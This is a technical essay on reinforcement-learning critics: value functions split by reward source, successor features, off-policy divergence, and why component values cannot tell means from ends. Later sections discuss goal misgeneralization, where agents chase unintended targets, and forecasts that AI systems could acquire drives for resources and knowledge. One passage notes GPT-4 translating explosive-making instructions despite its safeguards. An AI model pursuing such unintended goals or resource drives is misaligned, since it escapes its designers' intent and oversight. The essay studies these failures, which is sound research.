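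Whether setting a reward's weight to 0 changes behavior immediately depends on how the agent chooses actions. If it compares Q-values, it has no separately learned habits, so the change takes effect at once. But a PPO actor, such as the RND agent's or a language model trained with Safe RLHF, would behave the same way until it was trained again. For these agents, Byrnes's switch only lets retraining start with correct values, which is useful but much less powerful than instant control.

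Byrnes estimates the overhead of the split at "a few percent", because 20 outputs instead of one add few connections to a large network, and separating unrelated rewards might even make them easier to predict. This is plausible for computing time, but it's a guess, and MacGlashan and colleagues' simplest split critic performed significantly worse than the unsplit algorithm. The estimate also covers only one policy's values. Byrnes expects learning a separate policy for each reward to require several times the resources, and sees little safety benefit in it. The pantry example suggests some benefit, since the agent can value K correctly only if it has learned about a policy that goes to the pantry.

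### Successor features for many policies

One way to avoid a fixed library is to make the policy an input to the network. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, describe each policy by the weights z for which it is best, and estimate

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z) · w

A goal-conditioned value uses one input to set both the task and the policy. Here, w sets which rewards count and z sets which policy the agent follows. At K, counting only food gives 3.6 if z is the old policy and 6.3 if z is the food policy. The difference, 2.7, is how much food the agent forgoes by pursuing gold. The network can also estimate values for a z it never trained on, but those estimates aren't guaranteed to be accurate.

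Recent work aims to train an agent once and give it the reward afterwards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes the standard method. The agent learns successor features for a family of policies, one for each set of feature weights. At test time it receives some states labelled with their rewards, estimates the weights from them and uses the matching policy. In theory, this policy is optimal for any reward that is a weighted sum of the features, which would solve the pantry problem completely. Learned policies fall short of this, so *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) adds a search at test time for a better policy within the family. *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the agent choose a subgoal that suits the new reward, then actions that lead to it. The policies for choosing subgoals and actions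 are both derived from the same stored predictions.

All these methods assume that only the reward changes. *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) also lets the environment change, as long as its new behaviour is a weighted mixture of known patterns. The paper extends Barreto and colleagues' second theorem with terms that grow with the difference between the old and new environments. On a grid with unseen combinations of rewards and dynamics, its agent reached a policy accuracy of 93.6 per cent, against 86.7 per cent for a version of Borsa and colleagues' method.

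The features that work best may be hard to interpret. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives the features with the best expected performance and finds that they are the same for three quite different classes of tasks. In deterministic environments, they are the leading eigenfunctions of a matrix, which are patterns of numbers across the states rather than events such as eating or finding gold. An agent with these features could adapt to a new reward very well, but its value for K would be a sum of terms that have no names.

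## What learning many value functions at once costs

Adding value functions adds little difficulty as long as they all describe the policy the agent follows. Every step is then relevant to all of them, and ordinary temporal-difference learning usually works. Values for other policies are harder to learn, because only some of the agent's steps match what those policies would have done. The estimates can grow without limit unless the learning method includes special corrections.

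### Thousands of predictions about one policy

In *Acquiring a Broad Range of Empirical Knowledge in Real Time*, Modayil, White and colleagues had a robot follow the walls of a small pen while a laptop learned 2,160 predictions about the robot's sensors and features, over periods from 0.1 to 8 seconds. All the predictions used the same 6,065 on-or-off features, but each had its own weight for every feature, about 13 million weights in all. One round of learning took 55 milliseconds, so the laptop could easily update everything ten times a second. It used 400 megabytes of memory.

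To check accuracy, the researchers recorded the sensors for three hours and 20 minutes, then calculated what each prediction should have been. Every prediction was more accurate than the best constant guess. Because that is a weak test, they looked more closely at one prediction about a light sensor that reacted whenever the robot passed a lamp. By the end, its error was nearly the same as that of the best fixed weights, calculated from the whole recording. Its error was also lower than that of a conventional model that used the sensor's last 300 readings.

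Splitting a critic by reward source also leaves the learned total exactly the same, provided that each head is a weighted sum of fixed features and the learning rate and starting total match those of a single critic. As with drQ, the heads' updates add up to the single critic's update at every step.

### How a value can grow without any reward

Sutton and Barto call the dangerous combination of bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation the deadly triad. Function approximation means computing values from a limited set of shared weights, so changing one state's value also changes others. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), any two of the three are safe together. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, used bootstrapping and function approximation but learned from games played by its own current policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points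 out that deep Q-learning combines all three.

The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* show the problem with a single weight w. One state has a value of w, the next has a value of 2w, and the step between them gives no reward. If w is 10, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.1, the update is

w ← 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 20 − 10) = 10.8

The update was meant to bring the first state's value of 10 closer to its target of 18. But it also raised the second state's value to 21.6, so the target is now 19.44 and the gap has grown from 8 to 8.64. Each update multiplies w by 1.08, so after 100 updates w is about 22,000. A smaller learning rate only slows the growth.

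*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) has a similar example in which the second state leads back to itself, again without reward, so both true values are zero. An update in the second state lowers w, because 2w is above its target of 0.9 × 2w. When w is 10, that update lowers it by 0.4, while an update in the first state raises it by 0.8, so w shrinks only if more than two-thirds of the updates happen in the second state. An agent that follows the policy stays in the second state after one step, so w falls to zero. If the experience comes from another policy that keeps returning to the first state, w can grow forever.

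*Residual Algorithms* (Baird, 1995) gives the classic complete example. The version on the slides has seven states, which the agent's behaviour visits equally often. The critic is learning the values of a policy that always moves to the seventh state. Every reward is zero, so the critic would be exactly right with all eight of its weights at zero. It values each of the first six states at 2wᵢ + w₈ and the seventh at w₇ + 2w₈.

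Suppose that w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1. The first six states then have a value of 3 and the seventh has a value of 12. With a discount factor of 0.99, the error in each of the first six states is 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, so each update there raises the shared weight w₈ by 8.88 times the learning rate. The error in the seventh state is only −0.12, and because w₈ counts double there, the update lowers w₈ by 0.24 times the learning rate. There are six such increases for every decrease, and each increase in w₈ raises the targets further.

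The weights grow without limit even if the algorithm uses exact averages instead of random samples. They stop growing if it updates states as often as the target policy would visit them. Baird proposed reducing the squared error directly, while allowing for the change each update makes to the target. This always converges, but to a different answer from the one ordinary temporal-difference learning gives.

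Divergence is worse than a loss of detail for anyone using a critic to find out why a state is worth reaching, because the critic would show an enormous value that no reward accounts for.

### Importance ratios

One problem with off-policy experience is that the agent takes the wrong actions. The standard correction multiplies each sample by an importance ratio,

ρ = π(a | s) / b(a | s)

where π is the policy that the prediction is about and b is the policy that the agent follows. Suppose that the prediction is about always going forward, and the agent chooses among three actions at random. The ratio is then 1 ÷ 1/3 = 3 for a step forward and 0 for any other step.

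Over several steps, the ratios multiply. A sequence of ten forward steps has a weight of 3¹⁰ = 59,049, and any other ten-step sequence has a weight of zero. The estimate is correct on average, since only one sequence in 59,049 is all forward steps, but it is nearly always zero and occasionally enormous. A robot that chose an action ten times a second for seven hours would produce about 25,000 separate ten-step sequences, and most likely none of them would be all forward steps.

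Bootstrapping avoids these long products by correcting one step at a time and using a stored value for the rest. However, a one-step ratio corrects only for the choice of action, not for how often the agent visits each state. The two-state example has only one action, so the ratio is 1, but w still diverges.

### The update that Horde uses

Horde's demons learn with an algorithm called GQ(λ). Each demon stores three vectors, each with one number per feature:

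- The weights θ give the demon's answer, θ · φ, where φ lists the features of the current state and action.
- A second set of weights, w, learns what error to expect from those features.
- The trace e keeps a fading record of recent features, so that an error can also correct earlier predictions.

All three start at zero. After an action a takes the robot from s to s′, the demon makes these updates:

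1. Average the features of the next actions, weighted by how likely the target policy is to take them: φ̄ = Σ π(a′ | s′) φ(s′, a′).
2. Compute the error: δ = c + (1 − γ′)z + γ′ θ · φ̄ − θ · φ. Here c is the cumulant, z is the terminal cumulant and γ′ is the probability that the prediction continues at s′.
3. Update the trace: e ← φ + γλρe. Here γ is the probability of continuing at s, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back errors reach.
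4. Update the answer: θ ← θ + α_θ [ δe − γ′(1 − λ)(w · e)φ̄ ].
5. Update the expected error: w ← w + α_w [ δe − (w · φ)φ ].

If the target policy would never have taken a, ρ is zero and the trace drops everything before the current step. If the actions match, λ limits the trace's growth. In one of the Horde experiments, Sutton and colleagues set λ to 0.4 and γ to 0.98. With these settings and a ratio of 3, ten matching steps would multiply an old entry by about 5, compared with 59,049 from the ratio alone.

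The second term in step 4 prevents the runaway growth. In the two-state example, with θ in place of the single weight, the ordinary update raises θ from 10 to 10.8. Suppose that w has learned to expect the error of 8, and λ is 0. The new update is

θ ← 10 + 0.1 × (8 − 0.9 × 8 × 2) = 9.36

Now θ moves towards its correct value of zero, because the update accounts for its own effect on the target. But w takes time to learn, so when both learning rates are small, θ reaches zero in this example only if α_w is more than 0.8 times α_θ.

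The time per update grows in proportion to the number of features, or more slowly if most features are off. Memory use differs more between learning methods. The demon that learned to seek light had 27,675 features, so its three vectors held about 83,000 numbers. When all the predictions are about the agent's own policy, ordinary temporal-difference learning needs no w vector, and predictions with the same time scale can share a trace.

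### Emphatic and newer methods

Emphatic temporal-difference learning, which Hanna credits in lecture slides to Mahmood, Yu, White and Sutton, changes how much each update counts. In its simplest form, each update gets a weight

F ← 1 + γρF

where ρ is the ratio for the previous action. A state therefore counts for more if the target policy would often reach it from the states the agent visits. In the two-state example, if the experience covers both states equally, the second state gets 19 times as much weight as the first. It needs only a little more than twice as much for w to shrink.

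This method needs no second set of weights, but F again involves multiplying ratios across steps. With a ratio of 3 and a discount factor of 0.9, ten matching steps in a row raise F from 1 to about 32,700.

Gradient methods like GQ(λ) don't diverge on Baird's example, but they converge slowly there, as Yao (2023) notes in *Baird Counterexample is Solved*. *R-GTD* (2026) compares several methods on this example by how far their final weights are from the correct ones, averaged over 30 runs. GTD2, an older gradient method, had an error of 1.58. The best version of the paper's new method had an error of 0.73, which is not clearly better than the 0.74 of a method from 2017.

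### A thousand policies on one robot

White, Modayil and Sutton (2012) tested off-policy learning on a larger scale in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*. Their robot drove around a two-metre pen. Half the time it repeated its last action, and otherwise it chose one of five at random. It learned 795 predictions, one for each combination of 53 sensors, three time scales and five policies. Each policy repeated a single action, such as driving forward. The robot learned with GTD(λ), an algorithm closely related to GQ(λ) that estimates the values of states instead of actions.

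The researchers paused learning about every five seconds, had the robot follow one of the five policies for five seconds, and compared the predictions with what the sensors measured. By the end, the average error was lower than that of a constant guess, and no prediction had diverged. A round of learning took 45 milliseconds.

Earlier runs had diverged when α_θ was larger or α_w was smaller, as we would expect from the two-state calculation. But even in the successful run, α_w was only a thousandth of α_θ, so the correction must have built up slowly. These predictions were probably much less prone to divergence than the two-state example, so the experiment is only modest evidence that the correction works in hard cases.

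Test runs took up half of the robot's 7.3 hours, and testing 1,000 policies for 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours per round. White and colleagues therefore estimated the error during learning, using a running average of δ(e · w), which needs only one extra number per demon. When they reset the weights partway through a check with 265 predictions, both this estimate and the error in test runs reacted quickly.

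The researchers then trained 1,000 predictions about 1,000 randomly generated policies for seven hours on a desktop computer, at 85 milliseconds a round. The estimated errors fell clearly, but the estimate measures only how far a prediction is from the answer the algorithm would settle on, and that answer could itself be wrong if the features are poor. This evidence is therefore weaker than the evidence for the 795 predictions, which the researchers compared with real sensor readings.

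### Heads that share a network

Most split critics are neural networks whose heads share their earlier layers, so an extra head adds few parameters. If the last shared layer has 256 units, each head has one weight per unit and a constant, or 257 parameters. In a network like SAC-D's, with two layers of 256 units, the second layer alone has 65,792. SAC-D trains a pair of critics, so each extra reward source adds 514 parameters.

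The main problem is interference between the heads. Training each head to reduce its own error changes the shared layers, which can increase the error of other heads. As a result, the sum of the heads is not guaranteed to match what a single critic would have learned, as it was with fixed features.

MacGlashan and colleagues measured how much learning many value functions at once hurts performance in eight simulated environments, including Lunar Lander and several walking robots. They kept the previously published settings for SAC, the version with a single value function. The simplest split critic, which took the lower estimate for each reward source separately, did significantly worse than SAC. SAC-D, which uses the critic with the lower total, performed close to SAC in most environments, but not in Ant, a four-legged robot.

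Episodes in Ant rarely end early, so the critic had few examples of all future progress, control costs and bonuses for staying healthy disappearing at once. Suppose the critic expected 100 from progress and −80 from control costs. A single head would be wrong by 20, with a squared error of 400. Two heads would have squared errors of 10,000 and 6,400, an average of 8,200. A split is supposed to reveal opposing rewards and costs, but here they also destabilized training. MacGlashan and colleagues supported this explanation by training on a version of Ant that never ends early. Both algorithms improved, and the gap between them became much smaller.

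The other remedy was conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), which combines the heads' gradients so that the head that gains least from each update gains as much as possible. In practice, it gave less weight to heads with very large errors. With CAGrad, the split critic slightly outperformed SAC overall, though its scores varied more. It significantly outperformed SAC on the hard version of Bipedal Walker.

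That improvement took a lot of computing time. On the same task, SAC made 174 training steps per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. The extra heads therefore slowed training by about 18 per cent, and adding CAGrad to prevent interference made it almost seven times slower than with SAC alone. Some of this slowdown may be avoidable, since the researchers used a general-purpose optimizer for CAGrad's calculation.

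### Conflicts in the actor

The reward terms can also produce conflicting updates to the actor, even if the critic predicts each term perfectly. With a single critic, the conflict is hard to see because the rewards are already summed. A split critic lets the designer compute a separate actor gradient for each term and deal with the conflict.

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* uses projection to handle conflicting gradients. Suppose the task's gradient is (2, 0) and the gradient for saving energy is (−1, 1), each pointing towards improvement in its own objective. Adding them gives (1, 1), so the energy gradient undoes half of the task's progress. Projection removes the part of the energy gradient that points against the task, leaving (0, 1), and the total becomes (2, 1).

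The paper compares three versions with PPO on 13 standard robot tasks and two custom ones, running and throwing, with extra objectives such as stride length and energy use. The table gives the average change in reward, measured as the difference between two scores divided by their average.

| Method | Standard tasks | Custom tasks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split critic only | +2.1% | −12.0% | +0.2% |
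| Split critic and projection, all terms equal | +4.8% | −17.3% | +1.9% |
| Split critic and projection, task terms first | +4.6% | +41.2% | +9.5% |

Splitting the critic made almost no difference by itself. The benefit came from using the separate values to resolve conflicts and from the designers' decision about which terms mattered most. On the standard tasks, gains tended to be larger where more pairs of terms conflicted. Training took up to 54 per cent longer, almost entirely because of the projections.

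Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) report a similar pattern in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*. Their wheeled robot had to search for objects and explore an area while staying out of sight. Its score was hypervolume, which is higher when the robot does well on all its objectives together. The full method scored 0.291, and removing projection lowered this to 0.187. In a separate comparison that kept projection, a critic with separate heads scored 0.264 and a shared critic scored 0.246, a difference of about one standard deviation. Giving more weight to the objectives that were furthest behind raised the separate heads' score to 0.291.

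Extra heads can bring large gains when they separate situations that a single critic would confuse. In *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained one actor on many levels of a game and gave the critic a separate head for each environment. In one of their examples, the best of three actions earns 1 in an easy environment and 0.4 in a hard one. If the agent nearly always chooses it, a shared critic predicts about 0.7 for both. Training then encourages the worst action in the easy environment, because it earns 0.8, and discourages the best action in the hard one, because it earns less than predicted. Across 16 games, separate heads raised the average score on unseen levels by 40.8 per cent. Because these heads are split by environment, the result doesn't show that splitting by reward source would help as much.

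Designers can avoid interference in the critic by giving each source its own network, as Agent57 does for task reward and exploration bonuses. The number of weights then grows roughly in proportion to the number of sources.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that networks share their earlier layers unless it says otherwise.

| Design | Parameters | Data | Stability | What it preserves |
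|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single value | One output | The agent's experience | The baseline for the other designs | The expected total |
| One head per reward source | 257 more per source with 256 shared units | The same, with each reward labelled by source | Good for one policy, but heads can interfere | How much comes from each source |
| Separate networks for task and bonus | About twice as many | The same, with the bonus kept separate | No interference between the two critics | How much comes from the task and from the bonus |
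| Return distribution | 51 outputs per action in C51 | The same as for a single value | Converges for a fixed policy, but may keep changing while the policy improves | The probability of each total |
| General value functions for the agent's policy | One weight per feature for each prediction | The same, with any signals to predict | Good with fixed features | Future amounts of any chosen signal |
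| General value functions for other policies | Three numbers per feature for each demon in GQ(λ) | Behaviour that sometimes matches each policy | Can diverge without corrections | What would happen under a different policy |
| Goal-conditioned values | One network with the goal as an extra input | Experience that covers many pairs of states and goals | Prone to instability | How quickly the agent can reach each goal |
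| Successor features | One output per feature for each action and stored policy | The agent's experience for one policy, off-policy learning for several | Good for one policy, with off-policy risks for several | Which features will follow, whatever their reward weights |

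## Why a split by reward source does not identify instrumental subgoals

None of these designs labels a state as a means or an end, although the critic split by reward source can look as if it does. At K it stores 3.6 for food and 8.1 for gold. Since K holds only a key, the key seems to be an instrumental subgoal, a state worth reaching only because of what it leads to. But a reader has to know already that K holds only a key. The stored values can't supply that information, for the following reasons:

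1. A component value is the expected discounted sum of later rewards from one source.
2. The path to those rewards doesn't appear in the sum.
3. Whether a state is a means depends on the path from it to the reward, and on what the agent could get without it.
4. The component values at a state therefore can't settle whether it is a means.

The first premise is the definition, and the second follows from it. The third needs more support. According to Arbital's reference article *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, we can usually judge terminal value at a single event, but instrumental value is "a nonlocal property of an event" that depends on the event's real or expected future. Adding up instrumental values can therefore count the same good several times. In the corridor, the values of S, K, D and F add up to 45.23, although the agent collects only 14 points. A component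 value also depends on the future, but it records only how much reward to expect from its source.

### A twin of the corridor

We can prove the conclusion with a second world in which K contains no key. The agent's next step from K gives a reward of 3.6 from food and 8.1 from gold and ends the episode.

| | Corridor | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| Food and gold values at S | (3.24, 7.29) | (3.24, 7.29) |
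| Food and gold values at K | (3.6, 8.1) | (3.6, 8.1) |
| What follows K | The door, then food, then gold | Food and gold at once |
| Role of K | A means | The place of payment |

These values are exact, so a larger network or longer training wouldn't help. A finer split wouldn't help either. If the designer divided food into ten kinds, another twin could give the discounted amount of each kind at K. A return distribution has the same problem, because a twin can give a random reward at K, drawn from that distribution.

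A reader who knew that food always comes in portions of 4 could rule out this twin, but the critic doesn't store such facts about the environment.

### Subtracting the immediate reward

The simplest way to tell the two worlds apart is to subtract the reward for the next step from the value. At K this leaves 11.7 in the corridor and 0 in the twin. This method works equally well with a critic that has only one output.

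When a state offers both immediate and later reward, the split does show the source of the later reward. The next step from D gives a food reward of 4, so subtracting it from (4, 9) leaves (0, 9), which shows that the rest is gold. With a single value, the same subtraction would leave 9 without showing its source.

However, the subtraction doesn't identify subgoals. All of the value at S comes from later rewards, though S is only where the agent starts. The same is true of the alcove beside S in the earlier example, which has a value of 0.9 × 10.53 = 9.48 even though it is a two-step detour.

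### Giving the key its own head

A designer could instead add a head that predicts whether the agent will pick up the key. If this head has a weight of 0, it adds nothing to the sum and has no link to the food or the gold. It would predict 1 at S even if the key opened nothing and the agent happened to walk over it.

If the head has a positive weight, the key becomes a reward source. If the key is worth 3 points, S has component values of 3 for the key, 3.24 for food and 7.29 for gold. The critic now has a component for the key, but it represents the key as worth 3 points in itself.

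The reward for picking up the key can also change what the agent does. Suppose the door is unlocked and the key lies in the alcove, off the route. Fetching the key first is worth 3 + 0.81 × 10.53 = 11.53, while going straight to the door is worth 10.53. Any key reward above about 2 points would make the agent fetch a key it doesn't need.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that the damage can be much worse. Their example has three states:

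- The common state pays nothing, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε.
- The instrumental state comes next and costs 1 point per step. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal goal pays M points and sends the agent back to the common state.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 100. A full round takes 102 steps on average, and the agent earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. If the designer gives 5 points for the instrumental state instead of subtracting 1, the agent earns 105 points per round, or 1.03 per step, but it can earn 5 per step by staying in the instrumental state. The agent therefore stays there and loses a point per step under the true reward, which is the worst possible result.

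The example is so sensitive because the agent can't return to the terminal goal often but can stay in the instrumental state as long as it likes. In the original corridor, if the key gives reward only once, the agent can't keep collecting that reward, so rewarding the key there would do less harm.

Designers may also reward means unintentionally. When a reward model learns from people's choices between short recordings of an agent, people may prefer a recording that ends with the agent holding the key because they expect it to reach the gold. The standard method assumes that they judge only what happens within the recordings. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and take expected future reward into account, the learned reward can equal the value function plus a constant. This result assumes unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states. With longer recordings,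 the learned reward mixes reward and value. A critic trained on such a reward would count part of the key's usefulness as reward for the key itself, and splitting the critic wouldn't correct the error.

Potential-based reward shaping is a safer way to encourage progress because it leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state a potential Φ and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step. If K has a potential of 5 and every other state has 0, stepping to K adds 4.5 to the reward and leaving it subtracts 5. Discounted back to S, the two cancel, since 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0.

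A separate head for this shaping reward would show 0 at S and −5 at K. A reader could easily conclude that the agent should avoid the key. Serris and colleagues also found that such shaping made learning harder in tasks with terminal states. Depending on the potentials, it can encourage the agent to end an episode early or discourage it from reaching any terminal state, including the goal.

### A route around the key

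Successor features and goal-conditioned values can distinguish the corridor from its twin. The successor representation at K predicts visits to D, F and G in the corridor, but none of these visits in the twin. The product test on goal-conditioned values shows that K lies on a shortest route to the gold. These records therefore show the path through K, but not what would happen without K.

Comparing the corridor with the earlier variant shows the difference. In that variant, the door is unlocked and a route through a side room is equally short, but the agent still walks through K.

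| Record | Locked door, no side room | Unlocked door, side room |
|---|---|---|
| Food and gold values at K | (3.6, 8.1) | (3.6, 8.1) |
| Predicted visits from K to D, F and G | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | 1, 0.9, 0.81 |
| Goal-conditioned values at K for D, F and G | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 | 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 |
| K passes the product test from S to G | Yes | Yes |
| The agent needs K | Yes | No |

Exact goal-conditioned values for every pair of states would still be enough to work out whether the goal can be reached without K. If nothing is random, every pair with a value of 0.9 is one step apart, so a program could rebuild the map, delete K and look for another route. But this requires planning over the whole map, and small errors in the values could add or remove connections.

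In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar situation with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that moved through small mazes described in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. With the door removed, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

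Another maze had two equally short paths, one of them with a useless key on it. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in an identical maze without the key, a difference that could easily be due to chance with about 100 runs of each. Being on an agent's path is poor evidence of being necessary, since the agent often picked up a key it never needed.

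### Taking K away

To find out whether the agent needs K, we can close K, so that the agent can neither enter it nor get its key, and let the agent find the best remaining policy. If V₋K(S) is the value of that policy, the importance of K is V(S) − V₋K(S).

| World | Next reward after K | V(S) | V₋K(S) | Importance of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0 | 10.53 | 0 | 10.53 |
| Corridor with a route around K | 0 | 10.53 | 10.53 | 0 |
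| Twin | 11.7 | 10.53 | 0 | 10.53 |

The importance of K differs between the first two worlds, which could not be told apart using any record at K. But its importance is the same in the corridor and the twin, because the agent needs K in both. Distinguishing a necessary means from a state that is itself rewarded requires both the removal test and the immediate reward.

The agent also has to be able to change its policy after we close K. If it kept trying to walk through K, its value would fall to 0 in all three worlds, and the test would show only that the old policy relied on K.

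Importance can also take values in between. If the route around K took two extra steps, V₋K(S) would be 0.81 × 10.53 = 8.53, and K would be worth about 2 points.

A split by source is much more informative when combined with removal. Suppose the door is locked again, and a separate passage with no food leads from S to the gold in the same four steps. Without K, the agent would take this passage and have component values of (0, 7.29) at S. The original values were (3.24, 7.29), so K contributes 3.24 in food and nothing in gold. The agent therefore needs K only for the food, even though gold makes up 69 per cent of the value stored at K.

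The answer depends on whether we remove the square K or only the key. If the door is unlocked but there is no way around K, closing the square reduces V(S) to 0, while removing the key doesn't change V(S), because the agent must cross K but doesn't need the key.

Removing one thing at a time can also miss a necessary means. Suppose two keys are on equally short routes, and either opens the door. Removing either key leaves V(S) at 10.53, but removing both reduces it to 0. Testing every combination would detect this, but 20 candidate states have more than a million combinations.

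### What a critic would need to answer

A critic could learn the value of avoiding a state k with a modified form of Q-learning. With a learning rate of 1, the update is

Q₋ₖ(s, a) ← r + γ maxₐ′ Q₋ₖ(s′, a′)

unless the action leads to k, in which case the new value is 0. In the corridor, the agent's only step from S leads to K, so it gets a value of 0. With the unlocked side room, a step to that room gets 0.9 × 11.7 = 10.53. This simple rule assumes that no reward is negative. Otherwise, entering k could look like a good way to escape a penalty.

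These values can still be split into food and gold, as long as every head uses the next action with the highest total among those that avoid k. The designer also needs either a separate value function for each candidate k or a network that takes k as an extra input, as a goal-conditioned network takes a goal. Horde's demons could also predict these values, just as the earlier demon predicted whether the door would open without the key.

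Experience is the harder requirement to meet. An agent that always walks through K never finds out whether the side room leads anywhere. To find out, it has to try that room, learn from another agent's attempts or use an accurate model of the environment. Without any of these, a network's estimate of V₋K(S) would be a guess.

### Testing what an agent acts for

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a related test that guarantees an outcome instead of removing a state. Under this test, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

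In the corridor with a side room and a locked door, going through the side room is worth nothing because the agent arrives at the door without a key. If we guarantee that the agent has the key on that route too, the route is worth 10.53, the same as going through K. The agent therefore goes to K for the key.

Suppose a bell also rings whenever the agent enters K. Guaranteeing the bell on the side-room route wouldn't make that route any better, so the bell is a side effect. Successor features can't distinguish the bell from the key in this way, because they would predict both equally well. If the door is unlocked, the side-room route is already just as good, so the key gives the agent no reason to prefer K.

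The test treats means and ends alike. The agent also intends to get the food and the gold, because guaranteeing both would make waiting at S just as good. Ward and colleagues want this result. In their example, a robot fetching coffee also intends to get the beans and operate the machine.

We can't tell means from ends without a causal graph that shows how decisions lead to outcomes and which outcomes contribute directly to the agent's utility (the quantity it tries to maximize). Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the graph has a path from its decision through that outcome to some utility. In the corridor, the path runs from the choice of route to the key, the door and then the gold. The component values at K contain none of these links.

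The test also has a version for agents whose utility is unknown. Researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This gives the same result as the original test if the agent always adapts optimally and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so. Real systems may not meet these conditions.

One of the examples given for the test shows the problem. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the test implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user. A more plausible explanation is that the extra sentence made the danger easier for GPT-4 to detect.

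### Means and ends in a learned agent

The terms "means" and "end" can describe the designer's reward, the critic's values or the actor's behaviour, and these can differ. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun where the only reward came from a coin at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

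The critic gave high values at the end of the level, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference, so it had not learned to value the coin either. When the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's value was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it all 114 times.

The designer's goal was therefore the coin, while the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall and the actor's goal was to move right. A critic split by reward source would have had one head, labelled "coin". That label would correctly name the source of the training reward, but not what the critic assigned high value to or what the actor's goal was. The actor learned by PPO, so relabelling the critic after training wouldn't have changed the actor's behaviour.

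Langosco and colleagues also tested a case where the agent learned to pursue a means. In Keys and Chests, an agent is rewarded for each chest it opens, which uses up one key. They trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory.

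All the training reward came from chests, so a split critic would have attributed the value of a surplus key to "chests". Someone reading that label would conclude that the agent collected keys as a means to open chests, but it collected them even when they brought no further reward.

### Whether a means can become an end

Alignment researchers disagree about how readily an agent keeps valuing a means after it stops serving its purpose. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay on the blog Less Wrong, starts with an ideal decision-maker that assigns utility only to outcomes and calculates an action's expected utility from its beliefs about what the action will cause. For this agent, instrumental value is only a shortcut in the calculation. If you take your car keys to go buy chocolate, then hear that an earthquake has destroyed the shop's chocolate, you put the keys back.

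On this view, a means has no value of its own, and its instrumental value, unlike the cached value at K, changes as soon as the relevant belief does.

According to the essay, real minds may not resemble the ideal, since the human brain probably doesn't clearly separate the two kinds of value or store the full history of how its values arose. The essay suggests investigating them with questions of the form "Would you do X if Y?", which is also how the removal test works.

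In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) takes seriously the possibility that advanced AI systems come to value some means as ends. Knowledge and resources help with many tasks, so training might produce a drive to acquire them even when they serve no further purpose. Kokotajlo considers a hypothetical AI that can do the work of a research engineer, and compares the possibility that it develops such a drive with several others, such as that it adopts its developers' written goals.

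The main argument that training could produce unintended goals is that many different goals would earn a high reward during training, including some that match the developers' intentions only in that setting. Humans are a partial analogy, since most of them care more about things like reputation and achievement than about the evolutionary success these once served. But the intended goals would also earn a high reward, so training might well produce those instead. Drives for knowledge or resources are also only a small part of the goals that correlate with reward.

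Three forecasters gave chances of 50, 80 and 50 per cent that goals that merely correlated with reward in training, such as making a score counter go up, would feature prominently. This category is broader than means that have become ends, so the figures don't measure how likely a means is to become an end. The forecasters could also expect several kinds of goal to feature prominently in the same system.

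Keys and Chests shows that a trained agent can keep pursuing a means when it is useless, which counts against assuming that learned agents behave like the ideal decision-maker. It is weaker evidence for a lasting goal, because other objectives might explain the behaviour in these experiments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, and the agent had no chance to learn from the mazes with surplus keys.

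The difference between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end may partly be a matter of time. If the corridor agent keeps learning after the gold disappears, the value of K falls after three episodes, and the agent stops seeking the key for the sake of gold. If its weights no longer change, K keeps its old value indefinitely. An agent with a frozen critic could therefore act as if a means were an end, even though its training never rewarded the means itself.

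Training can correct the mistake only in situations where pursuing the means leads to different behaviour from pursuing the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares the goal of collecting chests with one that also rewards keys. In most levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, both goals lead to similar behaviour, because an agent that pursues keys still goes on to the chests. In most levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent that pursues keys makes long detours and reaches the chests late. A small number of levels where the behaviour differs may be enough. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue the coin.
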